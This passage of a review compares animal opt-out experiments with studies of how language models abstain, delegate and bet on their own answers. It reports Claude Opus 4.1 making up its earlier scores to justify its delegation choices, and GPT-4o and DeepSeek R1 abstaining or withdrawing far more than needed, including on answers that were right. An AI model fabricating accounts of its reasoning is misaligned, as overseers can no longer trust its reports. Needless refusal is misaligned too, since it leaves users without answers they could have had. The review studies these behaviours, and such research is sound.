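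Transfer to new stimuli without further training is a stronger control. Hampton suggests testing the dolphin with a 3,100-hertz tone and tones of 2,200 to 3,099 hertz. If it declined the difficult trials immediately, it could not be relying on the pitches it had learned. Foote and Crystal offered rats a choice before a test of time perception but did not try new stimuli, so the rats could have relied on learned cues. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (2011), Templer and Hampton tested monkeys' use of the option to decline under several new conditions. Hampton notes that an animal that passes a transfer test could still be relying on its response times, because difficult trials tend to be slower in any task.

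In a 1998 experiment, Smith and colleagues showed monkeys four random shapes in a row, then a test shape that might or might not have been among them. The monkeys remembered the middle two shapes less well, and declined the test more often when it showed one of them. Nothing about the test shape indicated its place in the list, so the monkeys could not see how difficult the test was. However, the option to decline appeared together with the test, so response competition and response times remain possible explanations. One monkey also often declined when the test shape was new, although it was usually right about new shapes when it took the test.

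In trials with nothing to remember, the experimenter controls what the animal knows, but the animal can also see that no image appeared. A high rate of declining on these trials alone could therefore be a response to that visible cue. The trials are more useful together with ordinary ones. Hampton considered whether his monkeys noticed from their posture or arousal that they had not been paying attention. That would explain the trials without an image only if the image itself triggered the attentive state. In a related experiment by Washburn and colleagues, a monkey still declined appropriately after magnetic stimulation of its brain disrupted its memory. No visible cue marked the lost memory, but the result comes from a single animal.

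Researchers can also test whether monitoring depends on different parts of the brain from the task itself. When they disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex in monkeys, confidence judgements became worse but accuracy did not. In one of these experiments, the monkeys used their response times as a cue only while this area was disrupted, which is evidence against the idea that monkeys always rely on their own visible hesitation. Monkeys do use some visible cues, though. In another experiment, image contrast changed their confidence but not their accuracy, much as it does in people.

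Of the experiments that Hampton assessed in detail, only his own excluded or made unlikely all the public explanations he considered, and his conclusion about introspection was still tentative. Fifteen years later, Subias and colleagues reported a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own cognitive processes, and that simple associative learning cannot fully explain the results. This consensus is based on many experiments with different weaknesses. It is reasonable for rhesus monkeys, which have passed several kinds of test, but an animal might solve each task in a different way.

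The animal and human experiments together suggest the following controls for an opt-out test:

1. Include forced trials at random among trials that offer a choice.
2. Compare chosen and forced trials at the same level of difficulty, not only overall.
3. Offer the choice before the test appears, with none of the test material visible.
4. Withhold feedback on individual trials, or at least delay it.
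5. Use new items and a new kind of task, and look at the first trials before the subject can learn from them.
6. Remove the knowledge needed for some trials, ideally without leaving a visible sign of its absence.
7. Check whether response times, hesitation or other observable cues could account for the choice to decline.
8. Vary the payoffs, and measure monitoring separately from the criterion for answering.

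## Opt-out, delegation and abstention tasks with language models

An experimenter can tell a language model in one sentence that it may decline to answer. The model gets no rewards during the test, so it cannot gradually learn which questions to avoid, as an animal might. But it may have learned this in training, because its training text contains plenty about which topics people find hard, and its developers may have rewarded it for declining certain kinds of question. It could therefore still use surface cues alone to decide when to decline.

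### The Delegate Game

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) replaced the option to decline a question with the option to pass it to a teammate. The model first takes a baseline test in which it has to answer every question. In the game, the prompt begins with 50 other questions and shows which of them the teammate got right. The model then sees a new question and either answers it or passes it on, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. The teammate is fictional, so the experimenter can set its accuracy.

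The best policy is to delegate whenever the model's own chance of being right is lower than the teammate's. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right, and the teammate is right on half of the questions it receives. If the model delegates 40 questions at random, the team's expected score is still 50. But if the model would have missed 30 of those 40, it gets 40 of its remaining 60 right and the teammate adds 20, which brings the team's score to 60.

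Ackerman used two published question sets, GPQA (447 difficult multiple-choice science questions) and SimpleQA (500 short-answer factual questions), and converted each into the other format to make four sets. The 17 models came out between February 2024 and August 2025. Their average accuracy on the baseline test ranged from 30% to 75% on multiple-choice questions and from 9% to 42% on short-answer questions.

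The main measure was the partial correlation between answering a question correctly in the baseline test and choosing to answer it in the game, which is the correlation that remains after a statistical model removes what surface cues can explain. These cues were the question's topic or subject area, its answer type or human-rated difficulty, its length, and its share of non-alphabetic characters. For models with accessible token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would answer the question correctly.

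Many models had a correlation reliably above zero, but few did on all four sets, and the highest correlation was only 0.3. Newer models tended to do better. The models did about equally well on factual and scientific questions.

Correctness in the baseline test is only a rough measure of how sure a model was of its answer. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman repeated the analysis on the multiple-choice questions using the entropy of the four answer probabilities, which is low when the model strongly favours one option. Most of these models delegated more when entropy had been high, and the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best one. Their token probabilities were only moderately informative about correctness, with AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.75, so some of the weakness in the first result came from the confidence signal rather than the decision to delegate.

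The willingness to delegate also limits the first correlation. Ackerman preferred partial correlations because they have a natural maximum of 1, but a correlation between two yes-or-no variables can reach 1 only if the model delegates exactly as often as it errs. If a model would get half the questions right but delegates only 10% of all questions, the correlation can be at most 0.33, even if the model would have missed every question it delegated. A low correlation can therefore come from poor monitoring or from an extreme criterion for delegating.

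### How much the surface cues mattered

Together, the surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's correctness or entropy did. For nearly 30% of the cues that reliably predicted delegation, the model got the direction wrong and more often delegated the kind of question on which it had done better than average. For example, several models more often delegated factual questions with numerical answers, although they were relatively good at those.

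The delegation game still improved on simpler methods. When Ackerman asked the models directly how confident they were, their ratings mostly followed surface cues more closely, and entropy less closely, than their delegation decisions did. In a version without a teammate, models gained a point for a right answer, lost a point for a wrong one and got nothing for passing. Their choices in this version also depended more on the estimated difficulty for people. Showing a model a teammate with its own record of successes and failures seems to discourage the model from simply acting on how hard a question looks.

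The remaining correlation might not reflect private information. Ackerman removed only the effects of the listed cues, which did not include other models' accuracy on the same questions, so some of the correlation could come from some questions being harder for models in general.

### Reluctance to delegate and unstable answers

If a model monitors itself well and acts on the result, its team should do better than either member alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did, and on only two of the four sets, beating its better member by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and by 8.6 points on the short factual ones. Most teams did much worse than their better member, so they would have scored higher if the model had always answered or always delegated.

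Nearly all the models took the teammate's record into account, delegating more often to a more accurate one. But some rarely delegated even when the teammate had got every earlier question right. The four OpenAI models favoured answering in all but one of the comparisons, while Grok 3 favoured delegating. In one example, Grok 3 passed a question to a teammate that had got only 5 of 50 right, and stated the answer it would have chosen itself. Ackerman suspects that training in conversational style causes these differences. They are differences in the criterion and provide little evidence of how well each model monitors itself.

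When the models chose to answer a question in the game, nearly 30% of their answers differed from those they gave in the baseline test, although nothing in the game gave them a reason to change. The baseline test was therefore an imperfect measure of which questions a model would have got right during the game. Newer models kept some of their advantage when Ackerman excluded the changed answers.

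Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions, but the explanations were unreliable. It gave its earlier score as 11 out of 50 when it delegated one question and as 32 out of 50 when it answered another. It had made up at least some of these scores, apparently to fit the decision.

### Measuring confidence before offering the choice

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured each model's confidence before it could abstain. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B the same 1,000 four-choice factual questions in several phases.

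In Phase 1, the model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers used 1,000 other questions to rescale the token probability of its choice so that it matched the share of correct answers. In a separate prompt, they also showed the model its answer and had it choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In Phase 2, a fifth option let the model abstain. In Phase 3, the researchers intervened on the network's activations. In Phase 4, the researchers told the model how confident it had to be to answer.

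The order matters because an option to abstain changes the probabilities of the other options. When GPT-4o's confidence was measured in Phase 4 itself, abstaining in that phase had a correlation of −0.91 with confidence and only 0.11 with the instructed threshold. Confidence measured that late already reflects the decision to abstain, so it cannot predict that decision independently. When Phase 1 confidence was used instead, the correlations were −0.69 for confidence and 0.63 for the threshold.

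GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in Phase 1. In Phase 2 it abstained on 56.6%, answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, which raised its accuracy on answered questions to 69.1%. It was more likely to abstain when its confidence in Phase 1 had been lower. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, the availability of related Wikipedia text or the strongest of ten measures of the question's content.

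Kumaran and colleagues described the decision with a threshold T and a "policy temperature" τ, which measures how gradually the model switches between answering and abstaining. If C is the confidence from Phase 1:

probability of abstaining = 1 / (1 + e^((C − T)/τ))

For GPT-4o, the threshold T was about 77% and τ was about 20 percentage points. A threshold of 77% would be best if the penalty for an error were about 3.3 times the reward for a right answer. But the estimate depends on the statistical model used. The published coefficients for a statistical model with confidence as its only predictor imply a threshold of about 56%.

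GPT-4o switches very gradually from answering to abstaining as its confidence falls. According to the formula, it would abstain on 73% of the questions with a confidence of 57% and on 27% of those with a confidence of 97%. Some of this apparent randomness may come from using confidence from one phase to predict decisions in another, since adding the fifth option changed how the model ranked the other four. The option it chose in Phase 1 was still the most probable of the four on only 82% of questions.

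### How well the models chose what to answer

The rise from 63.7% to 69.1% is small for a model that withheld more than half its answers. In a supplementary table, Kumaran and colleagues give an AUROC of 0.746 for GPT-4o's Phase 1 confidence on these questions. If the confidence values for right and wrong answers can be converted into normal distributions of equal width, GPT-4o would have been about 82% correct had it answered the same share of questions (43.4%) but chosen those with the highest confidence.

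The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Model | Accuracy in Phase 1 | Share answered in Phase 2 | Accuracy on those answered | Estimate for the most confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 43.4% | 69.1% | 82% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 56.2% | 71.4% | 78% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 18.0% | 76.7% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 72.8% | 57.1% | 60% |

(The accuracies on answered questions come from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers. Its text gives 73.1% for Qwen and 60.5% for Gemma, which do not match those counts.)

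Every model did better than random abstention would have, but worse than a simple rule based on its own token probabilities. GPT-4o gained about 5 of a possible 18 points. Out of 1,000 questions, it gave 300 right answers and 134 wrong ones, while the rule would have given roughly 356 right and 78 wrong. These estimates depend on the assumed distributions. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o on the questions used for rescaling. With that AUROC, the rule would reach about 94%, and the gap between GPT-4o and the rule would be larger.

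Cacioli selected the most confident answers, which did not show whether models would decline the right questions themselves. In this experiment they did so only weakly, mainly because they made poor use of the available confidence signal when deciding whether to abstain.

Abstention also followed the models' stated confidence, a much less accurate signal with AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.60. Stated confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers had accounted for token probabilities. For GPT-4o, adding it raised the pseudo-R², a measure of fit, from 0.153 to 0.215. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model evaluates its answer separately from producing it, and that this evaluation affects whether it abstains. That would be a form of self-assessment, but not a very accurate one. A general tendency to be cautious about certain questions could also affect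 both the confidence rating and the decision to abstain.

The researchers tried to exclude such tendencies by including ten measures of question content in their analysis. However, these measures captured only 23% of the variation in the numerical representations of the questions from which they were derived, so they could have missed many surface cues. The control for difficulty was better. It was GPT-4o's accuracy on each question over 20 runs with the options in different positions, which doesn't rely on the other three models' answers. Confidence still predicted those three models' abstention after adjusting for this measure. Their abstention therefore depends on more than GPT-4o's difficulty with a question, but the result doesn't show that it depends on whether the model's own answer is right.

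### The wording of the prompt and a missing model

In Phase 2, Kumaran and colleagues told the models that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". This wording probably raised the models' criterion for answering, which could explain why GPT-4o abstained so often. It also meant that a model might choose the fifth option because it judged that none of the other four was correct, which is an answer to the question, not a judgement about its own knowledge. Low confidence in Phase 1 would predict both this answer and abstaining because of uncertainty.

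The fifth option also competed with the others as a possible next token. When the evidence for the other four is weak, the model can choose the fifth without separately assessing its confidence, much as an animal may decline because no other response is strong enough. Ackerman tested this with a version of the Delegate Game in which the model first chose only whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. Delegation still tended to correlate with entropy, but less strongly. Competition between responses may therefore explain some of the effect in the original game, though the unusual two-step format could also have confused the models.

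Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in Phase 2. This makes sense for a study of what drives abstention, but it means that the finding that confidence predicted abstention in every model applies only to models that abstain fairly often. Llama may have had good information about its answers and a very low criterion for answering. Even then, a user would receive nearly all of its errors because it abstained so rarely.

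### Instructed thresholds

In Phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues did not use the misleading warning. They told the models to estimate the probability that their answer was right, without writing it down, and to answer only if that probability was above a given threshold. Otherwise, the models were to choose the fifth option, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

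All four models abstained more as the threshold rose and less when their Phase 1 confidence was high. For GPT-4o, the two effects were about the same size. The researchers calculated the instructed threshold at which a model with a given confidence would abstain half the time. If a model followed the instruction exactly, this threshold would equal its confidence. The table also shows the thresholds the models used in Phase 2.

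| Model | Threshold in Phase 2 | Instructed threshold for abstaining half the time at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 68% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 46% |

GPT-4o abstained far more than the instruction required. When it was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer if told to answer only above 46% confidence. When it was 60% confident, this threshold fell to about 10%. DeepSeek came closest to the right threshold on average, but it switched from answering to abstaining very gradually as the threshold rose. At 80% confidence, it would still answer about 35% of the time when told to answer only if it was more than 100% confident.

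Raising the confidence threshold in the instruction by 10 points increased GPT-4o's accuracy on answered questions by only about 1.1 points. Such an instruction therefore guarantees little about accuracy. A 90% threshold should leave only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right, provided the model's confidence is well calibrated and it follows the instruction.

Gemma initially hardly responded to the instruction, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. With this prompt, Gemma's abstention also depended on its confidence. The new wording gave Gemma no information about its answers, so a failure to abstain with a single prompt is weak evidence that a model cannot monitor itself.

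### Inserting confidence or doubt

If a model's policy makes poor use of its confidence, a clearer signal might help. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested how models respond to such a signal. They let a model reason about a problem, stopped it just before the end of its reasoning and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model then either answered or called a tool. The text before the inserted sentence was the same in both cases, so any systematic difference in delegation came from that sentence.

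The researchers tested nine open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families on 1,000 problems from each of two sets. One set had yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, and the models could use a web search tool. The other had questions about passages in the prompt, and the models could use a tool to find the most relevant passage. The researchers also ran each model without tools to record which problems it could solve unaided.

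In all 18 combinations of model and problem set, models delegated more after the sentence expressing doubt than after the one expressing confidence, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. One Gemma model delegated 13.4% of passage questions after the sentence expressing confidence and 79.9% after the one expressing doubt. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

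Saxena and Upadhyay then calculated what share of the changed decisions were appropriate, meaning that the model delegated a problem it had failed unaided or answered one it had solved. The median was 42%. Chance is usually below 50%, because if a model would solve 70 of the 100 problems it plans to answer, only 30 are worth delegating. The median improvement over changing the same number of decisions at random was only 2 points.

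The smallest Qwen model scored 18.8 points above chance on the passage questions, while the smallest Gemma model scored 7.9 points below. A model that always followed the sentence would change every decision it could and score exactly at chance, so a model that changes many decisions has little room to be selective. The number of appropriate changes was also unstable when the researchers repeated the experiment with random sampling, although each run used only 100 problems.

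Models that selected poorly may still have had information about their own answers. A model could treat the inserted sentence as a true statement about its confidence on this problem and act on it. But if its own confidence still had much influence, a sentence of doubt should mainly change decisions that were already close to the criterion. Among the problems the model had planned to answer, those are the ones it is most likely to get wrong, so the changes should have been clearly better than random, but for most models they were not.

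The models did a little better without any inserted sentence. In 17 of the 18 combinations, they delegated a larger share of the problems they had failed than of those they had solved, with a median difference of 5.6 percentage points. Weak monitoring was therefore already present, but the changes in delegation caused by the sentence depended little on it.

In one control, Saxena and Upadhyay isolated the models' delegation policy by replacing the tool with an expert described as free and always right. Delegating to this expert is never worse than answering, so a model can choose well without knowing its own ability. Yet the models answered between 19% and 96% of the problems themselves, depending on the model and problem set. They had failed between 11% and 45% of those problems unaided.

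The study shows that a statement of confidence can change what a model does even when the statement is unrelated to whether the model's answer is right. A better signal would therefore improve delegation only if the model also relied less on uninformative ones. Because the experimenters supplied the inserted sentences, the study does not show how informative a model's own expressions of doubt are. They also did not run the tools, and a search for a passage already in the prompt might not have helped.

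### Controls from the animal experiments

Each of the three studies meets some of the conditions for an opt-out test that came out of the work with animals:

| Control | Ackerman | Kumaran and colleagues | Saxena and Upadhyay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced trials mixed with chosen ones | No, separate test | No, separate phase | No, separate run |
| Comparison at equal difficulty | Partly, by statistical adjustment | Partly, by statistical adjustment | No |
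| Choice before the test appears | No | No | No |
| No feedback on the model's own answers | In some versions | Yes | Yes |
| Several kinds of item | Four question sets | One question set | Two problem sets |
| Knowledge removed on some trials | No | No | No |
| No visible hesitation to use as a cue | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Payoffs or criterion varied | Teammate's accuracy | Instructed thresholds | Free expert |

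The lack of mixed forced trials matters because the models' answers depend on the context. An experimenter could easily fix this by giving the model the same prompt twice, once allowing it to decline and once requiring an answer, since a language model, unlike an animal, can take the same trial twice without remembering the first.

Offering the choice before the test is harder. Hampton's monkeys could choose before seeing the test images because they were judging their memory of an earlier image. A model judging whether it knows a fact must see at least the question, which also reveals the topic, the length and any famous names. An experimenter can hide the answer options until after the choice, but not these cues. The timing of the choice controlled for such cues in the monkey experiment, but tests of this kind with models have to adjust for them statistically.

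A model that answers with a single letter or number produces no earlier text from which it could infer its own uncertainty, so hesitation is less of a problem there. In the experiments by Saxena and Upadhyay, however, the model could read its whole chain of reasoning before deciding. Phrases such as "let me double-check" are visible to any observer, as is an animal's wavering between two responses.

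None of the studies removed the knowledge a model needed to answer some of the questions. Kumaran and colleagues told their models that some questions might lack a correct option, but never created such questions. Those questions would mainly have tested whether a model can reject wrong options. Researchers could instead train two copies of a model on different sets of invented facts and ask both copies about all of them. This would more closely match the trials on which Hampton's monkeys had seen no image. The questions would look equally difficult, so each copy could decline the ones it hadn't been trained to answer only by detecting which facts it had learned.

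## Wagers and stakes as measures of confidence

When a subject declines a question, the experimenter doesn't find out whether its answer would have been right. In a wagering task, the subject answers every question and then bets on its answer. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey introduced this method in 2007 as post-decision wagering and claimed that it measures awareness directly.

In post-decision wagering, a person answers a question and chooses a small or large stake, which they win if the answer was right and lose if it was wrong. Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, gives two reasons to prefer bets to confidence ratings. Money gives people a motive to reveal what they know, and they don't have to interpret words like "confidence" or "awareness". Bets also suit subjects who cannot use a rating scale. Ruffman and colleagues had three-year-olds bet counters that they could exchange for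 stickers, and other researchers have trained monkeys to bet tokens.

Persaud, McLeod and Cowey concluded that people's knowledge was unconscious if they performed above chance but failed to bet high on their correct answers. One of their subjects was GY, a patient with blindsight, who could locate faint stimuli in the blind part of his visual field. He bet high after 48% of his correct responses there, which they considered no better than chance. But this figure is only a type-2 hit rate, and interpreting it requires knowing how often he bet high after errors. His bets would have contained no information about his accuracy if that rate was also 48%, but a lot if it was 5%.

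Clifford, Arabzadeh and Harris showed that a signal detection model could produce GY's results even when its answers and bets used the same evidence. Persaud replied that GY used this evidence well for his answers but not for his bets, which is hard to explain unless he lacked awareness. However, the payoffs and his attitude to losses could also explain this difference.

Anil Seth's more basic objection, in *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* (2008), is that no behavioural measure can detect awareness directly. This matters less for tests of whether a system monitors its own accuracy, because they don't have to settle whether it is conscious.

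### When betting high is always best

Suppose the stakes are £1 and £2, and p is the probability that an answer is right. For a stake s:

expected winnings = s × (2p − 1)

The larger stake is better whenever p is above 50%. In a two-choice task, p should never be below 50%, because a person who thought their answer was probably wrong would choose the other one. Betting £2 is therefore never worse than betting £1, however unsure the person is.

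For example, Anna gets 75% of her answers right and can tell which half have a 55% chance of being right and which half have a 95% chance. Ben also gets 75% right, but can't tell his good answers from his bad ones. With even stakes, both should make the high bet of £2 every time. Both would then have a type-2 AUROC of 0.5, although Anna knows much more about her answers. An experimenter who scored them only on how often they bet high after a correct answer would give both a perfect score.

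Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, point out that people do not bet to maximise their expected winnings. When Shields and colleagues let people bet one, two or three tokens at even stakes, answers with medium bets were more accurate than those with low bets. The bets were informative only because people did not bet optimally.

Different payoffs can make the best strategy informative. In the model of Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, a person who cares only about expected winnings should bet high when:

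p / (1 − p) > extra loss if wrong / extra gain if right

Suppose the low bet still wins or loses £1, but the high bet wins £2 or loses £5. The high bet now wins £1 more than the low bet if the answer is right and loses £4 more if it is wrong, so it is the better choice only when p is above 80%. Anna should now bet high only on her 95% answers, while Ben should always bet low. She expects to win about £0.88 per question and he expects £0.50.

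### Loss aversion

Most people dislike losing a pound more than they like winning one. Schurger and Sher argued in 2008 that this loss aversion could lead people to bet low. If a loss counts λ times as much as an equal gain, a person offered even stakes should bet high only when their probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). Fleming and Dolan's estimates of λ ranged from 1.94 to 4.53, with a mean of 2.74. The mean gives a criterion of about 73%, and the range runs from 66% to 82%. This calculation simplifies their model, in which the value of a gain or loss does not rise in proportion to the amount. Two people with the same information could therefore bet differently because they differ in loss aversion.

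Fleming and Dolan tested how the size of the stake affected the bets of 13 people, who judged whether a briefly shown string of letters was a word. The low bet was always 50p, while the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10. As the high bet rose, people used it less often after correct answers, although their sensitivity (d') on the word task did not change. Most of the effect was a change in their criterion for betting high.

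When the letters were hardest to see, higher stakes also made the bets less informative. Type-2 d' fell from 0.91 with a £1 bet to 0.50 with a £10 bet. Type-2 d' depends on how cautiously people bet, but more caution should have raised it slightly, so caution does not explain the fall. Fleming and Dolan suggest that the prospect of a large bet may interfere with how people monitor their own performance.

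Dienes and Seth compared bets with verbal confidence reports. Students memorised strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. One group of 40 bet one or two sweets on each judgement, and another group of 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. Accuracy was 65% in the betting group and 67% in the verbal group. The betting group bet only one sweet on 63% of judgements, while the verbal group called 46% of theirs guesses. Judgements made with high confidence were more accurate than the others by 10.5 percentage points in the betting group and 15.2 points in the verbal group, but this difference between the groups could be due to chance.

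The researchers also measured risk aversion by asking some of the students how much they would pay for a lottery ticket. Among 30 students who had bet, the more risk-averse ones had a lower type-2 d' (willingness to pay and type-2 d' correlated at 0.52). Among 20 who had given verbal ratings, risk aversion was not reliably related to type-2 d'.

Schurger and Sher had suggested letting people choose whether their winnings depended on their answer or on chance. Dienes and Seth tried this with 30 more students. After each judgement, the student picked one of two face-down cards, one of which won a sweet, and then chose whether to bet on the card or on the judgement. Nobody could lose anything. Students bet on the card 28% of the time. Their judgements were right 58% of the time when they bet on the card and 75% of the time when they bet on the judgement. This difference in accuracy was unrelated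 to their risk aversion.

The method works because there is only one prize. If the judgement is right with probability p and the card wins with probability q, the student is most likely to win the sweet by betting on the judgement when p is above q and on the card when p is below q. Dienes and Seth suggest using other sets of cards, such as two winning cards out of three. A student who bets on the judgement when one card in two wins, but on the card when two in three win, is between 50% and 67% sure of the judgement.

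### Proper scoring rules

With a proper scoring rule, people expect to score best when they report the probability they actually believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability r and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability is p:

expected penalty = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

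The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when r = p. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between r and the outcome would have the same fault as even stakes, because anyone more than 50% sure would do best to report 100%.

Adding a point for each right answer turns the Brier score into a set of bets without changing the best report:

| Stated probability | Points if right | Points if wrong | Expected points if the true probability is 70% |
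|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Raising reported confidence from 90% to 100% lowers the Brier penalty by only 0.01 if the answer is right but raises it by 0.19 if the answer is wrong. If Anna and Ben both report honestly, her average penalty is 0.148 and his is 0.188, so the rule now distinguishes them.

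A scoring rule does not remove loss aversion, however. If losses count 2.74 times as much as gains, someone who is 80% sure does best in this set of bets by reporting only 59%. The reports would still be in the right order, so metacognitive sensitivity would be unaffected, but calibration would suffer. The rule also does not show whether the probability came from a surface cue, since Anna might only have noticed that half the questions looked hard.

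### Networks that bet on their own answers

In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) built neural networks to reproduce the three results of Persaud, McLeod and Cowey. They argue that an ordinary network can use its knowledge only in its own task. To bet on its answers, it needs a second network that can read its states.

In the simulation of blindsight, the first network learned to reproduce its input pattern as its output, and its most active output unit gave the location of the stimulus. The second network calculated the difference between each input unit and the matching output unit. It combined these differences to choose a high or low bet, and it learned to bet high when the first network was right. Fifteen copies were then tested on the training patterns and on versions with added noise, which stood for GY's faint stimuli.

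The networks located 80.0% of the clear patterns and 78.5% of the noisy ones. Pasquali and colleagues call a bet advantageous if it is high after a right answer or low after an error. The share of advantageous bets was 66% for clear patterns but only 48.5% for noisy ones, which they describe as chance. The underlying counts suggest a different interpretation:

| | Clear patterns | Noisy patterns |
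|---|---|---|
| High bets after right answers | 63% | 37% |
| High bets after errors | 23% | 9% |
| All high bets | 55% | 31% |
| Advantageous bets | 66% | 48.5% |
| Advantageous bets expected if the same number of high bets were placed at random | 53% | 39% |

Noisy patterns mainly made the networks bet high less often. The networks were still about four times as likely to bet high after a right answer as after an error. The simulation therefore reproduces a result like GY's even though the bets still contain information about correctness, which supports the objection to using the number of high bets as a measure of awareness.

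The second simulation, of the letter-string task, tested whether betting could transfer to new material. The second network learned to bet while the first network processed random patterns. The researchers then reset the first network and trained it on letter strings. They left the second network unchanged, so it could not have memorised which strings to bet high on. After short training, the first network classified 71.8% of strings correctly, and 56% of the bets were advantageous. After long training, it classified 98% correctly. In the third simulation, of a card-gambling task, the second network instead read the first one's hidden units and learned to bet during the task.

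These experiments show that a small network can learn to bet on another network's accuracy by reading its error. Pasquali and colleagues do not claim that this is enough for awareness, and Dienes and Seth note that simple algorithms can learn to bet well without being conscious. The match with human data is weak evidence about people, because the researchers chose the noise and the length of training to imitate low awareness. The experiments matter for self-knowledge mainly because the bets used the first network's own errors. A second network that received only the input could have learned which patterns were difficult, but not how the first network had processed them.

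### Costly errors in a prompt

A prompt can tell a language model that an error would have serious consequences, although the model faces none. Servajean and Servajean did this with the three two-choice tasks from their study of confidence ratings. The prompt either mentioned no risk or described one of the two answers as high-risk. The table shows the type-1 criterion c, which should fall when the first answer is risky and rise when the second is.

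| Task | Model | First answer risky | No risk mentioned | Second answer risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | −0.63 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | −1.21 | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | −0.43 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | −0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | −1.43 | −0.03 | 0.77 |
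| Missing "the" | DeepSeek | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Missing "the" | Mistral | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Only GPT-5 shifted clearly in the right direction in every case. The other two models usually shifted in that direction too, but by less. An ideal observer's best criterion is the logarithm of the ratio between the penalties for the two errors, divided by d'. Given the d' values from the confidence experiment, GPT-5's criterion of 1.00 in the speech-or-writing task would be best if the penalty for the risky error were about ten times the penalty for the other. DeepSeek's criterion of 0.23 would be best if it were less than twice as large.

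A model could become cautious without using any information about its uncertainty by replacing some of its risky answers at random, but this would lower d'. If an unbiased observer with a d' of 2 replaced a random half of its "right" answers with "left", its criterion would rise to about 0.8, but its d' would fall to about 1.2. In the sentiment task, GPT-5's criterion moved by 1.56 between the two risk prompts with no clear change in d', so the model must have changed mainly the answers for which its evidence was weak.

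The result is less clear in GPT-5's other tasks, where d' differed by 18% to 41% between some prompts. Even in the sentiment task, the sentences with weak evidence were probably the ambiguous ones, so the experiment does not show privileged access.

### Bets without stakes

In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 language models 524 questions in six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. After each answer, the model had to say whether it would keep or withdraw the answer, and whether it would bet that the answer was correct. The paper's sample questions specify no stake for the bet and no penalty for withdrawing, so the bet is another yes-or-no question about confidence. Most of the results use only the withdrawals.

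The main measure is the share of wrong answers a model withdraws minus the share of right answers it withdraws. For eight models, this difference averaged at least 15 percentage points over the first five areas, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average, at 39.4. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept almost all their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers in these areas, although nearly all its answers were right in the four areas that Cacioli scored for accuracy.

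This difference depends on the criterion as well as on monitoring. The ideal observer in the explanation of type-2 analysis, with a d' of 2, would have a difference of 45 points with a moderate criterion but only 18 with a very cautious one. Without stated stakes, each model has to set its own criterion, so the ranking partly compares how the models interpret the question. Cacioli acknowledges that the answers may reflect response style as much as monitoring.

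The paper also claims that more accurate models tend to monitor themselves less well, but the correlation it reports between accuracy and the withdrawal measure is only 0.16, close to zero. It cites the first version of Cacioli's study of open questions as support, but that version's result did not hold after later corrections.

The sixth area did have payoffs. The model could answer directly for one point if right, ask for a hint and earn at most half a point, or decline for a quarter of a point. Answering directly is therefore best when the model has a more than 50% chance of being right, even if the hint guarantees a right answer.

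Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as monitoring without regulation. But its score of 0.91 means that about nine in ten of its answers were right. Taking a perfect hint on only the questions it got wrong would have raised its score to just about 0.955. Almost always answering directly was therefore close to the best strategy, so this result is weak evidence about self-knowledge, much like high bets at even stakes. DeepSeek R1 declined 98.6% of the questions and scored 0.253. This suggests that the payoffs did not guide its choices, but the sample question does not list them, so the model may not have been told what they were.

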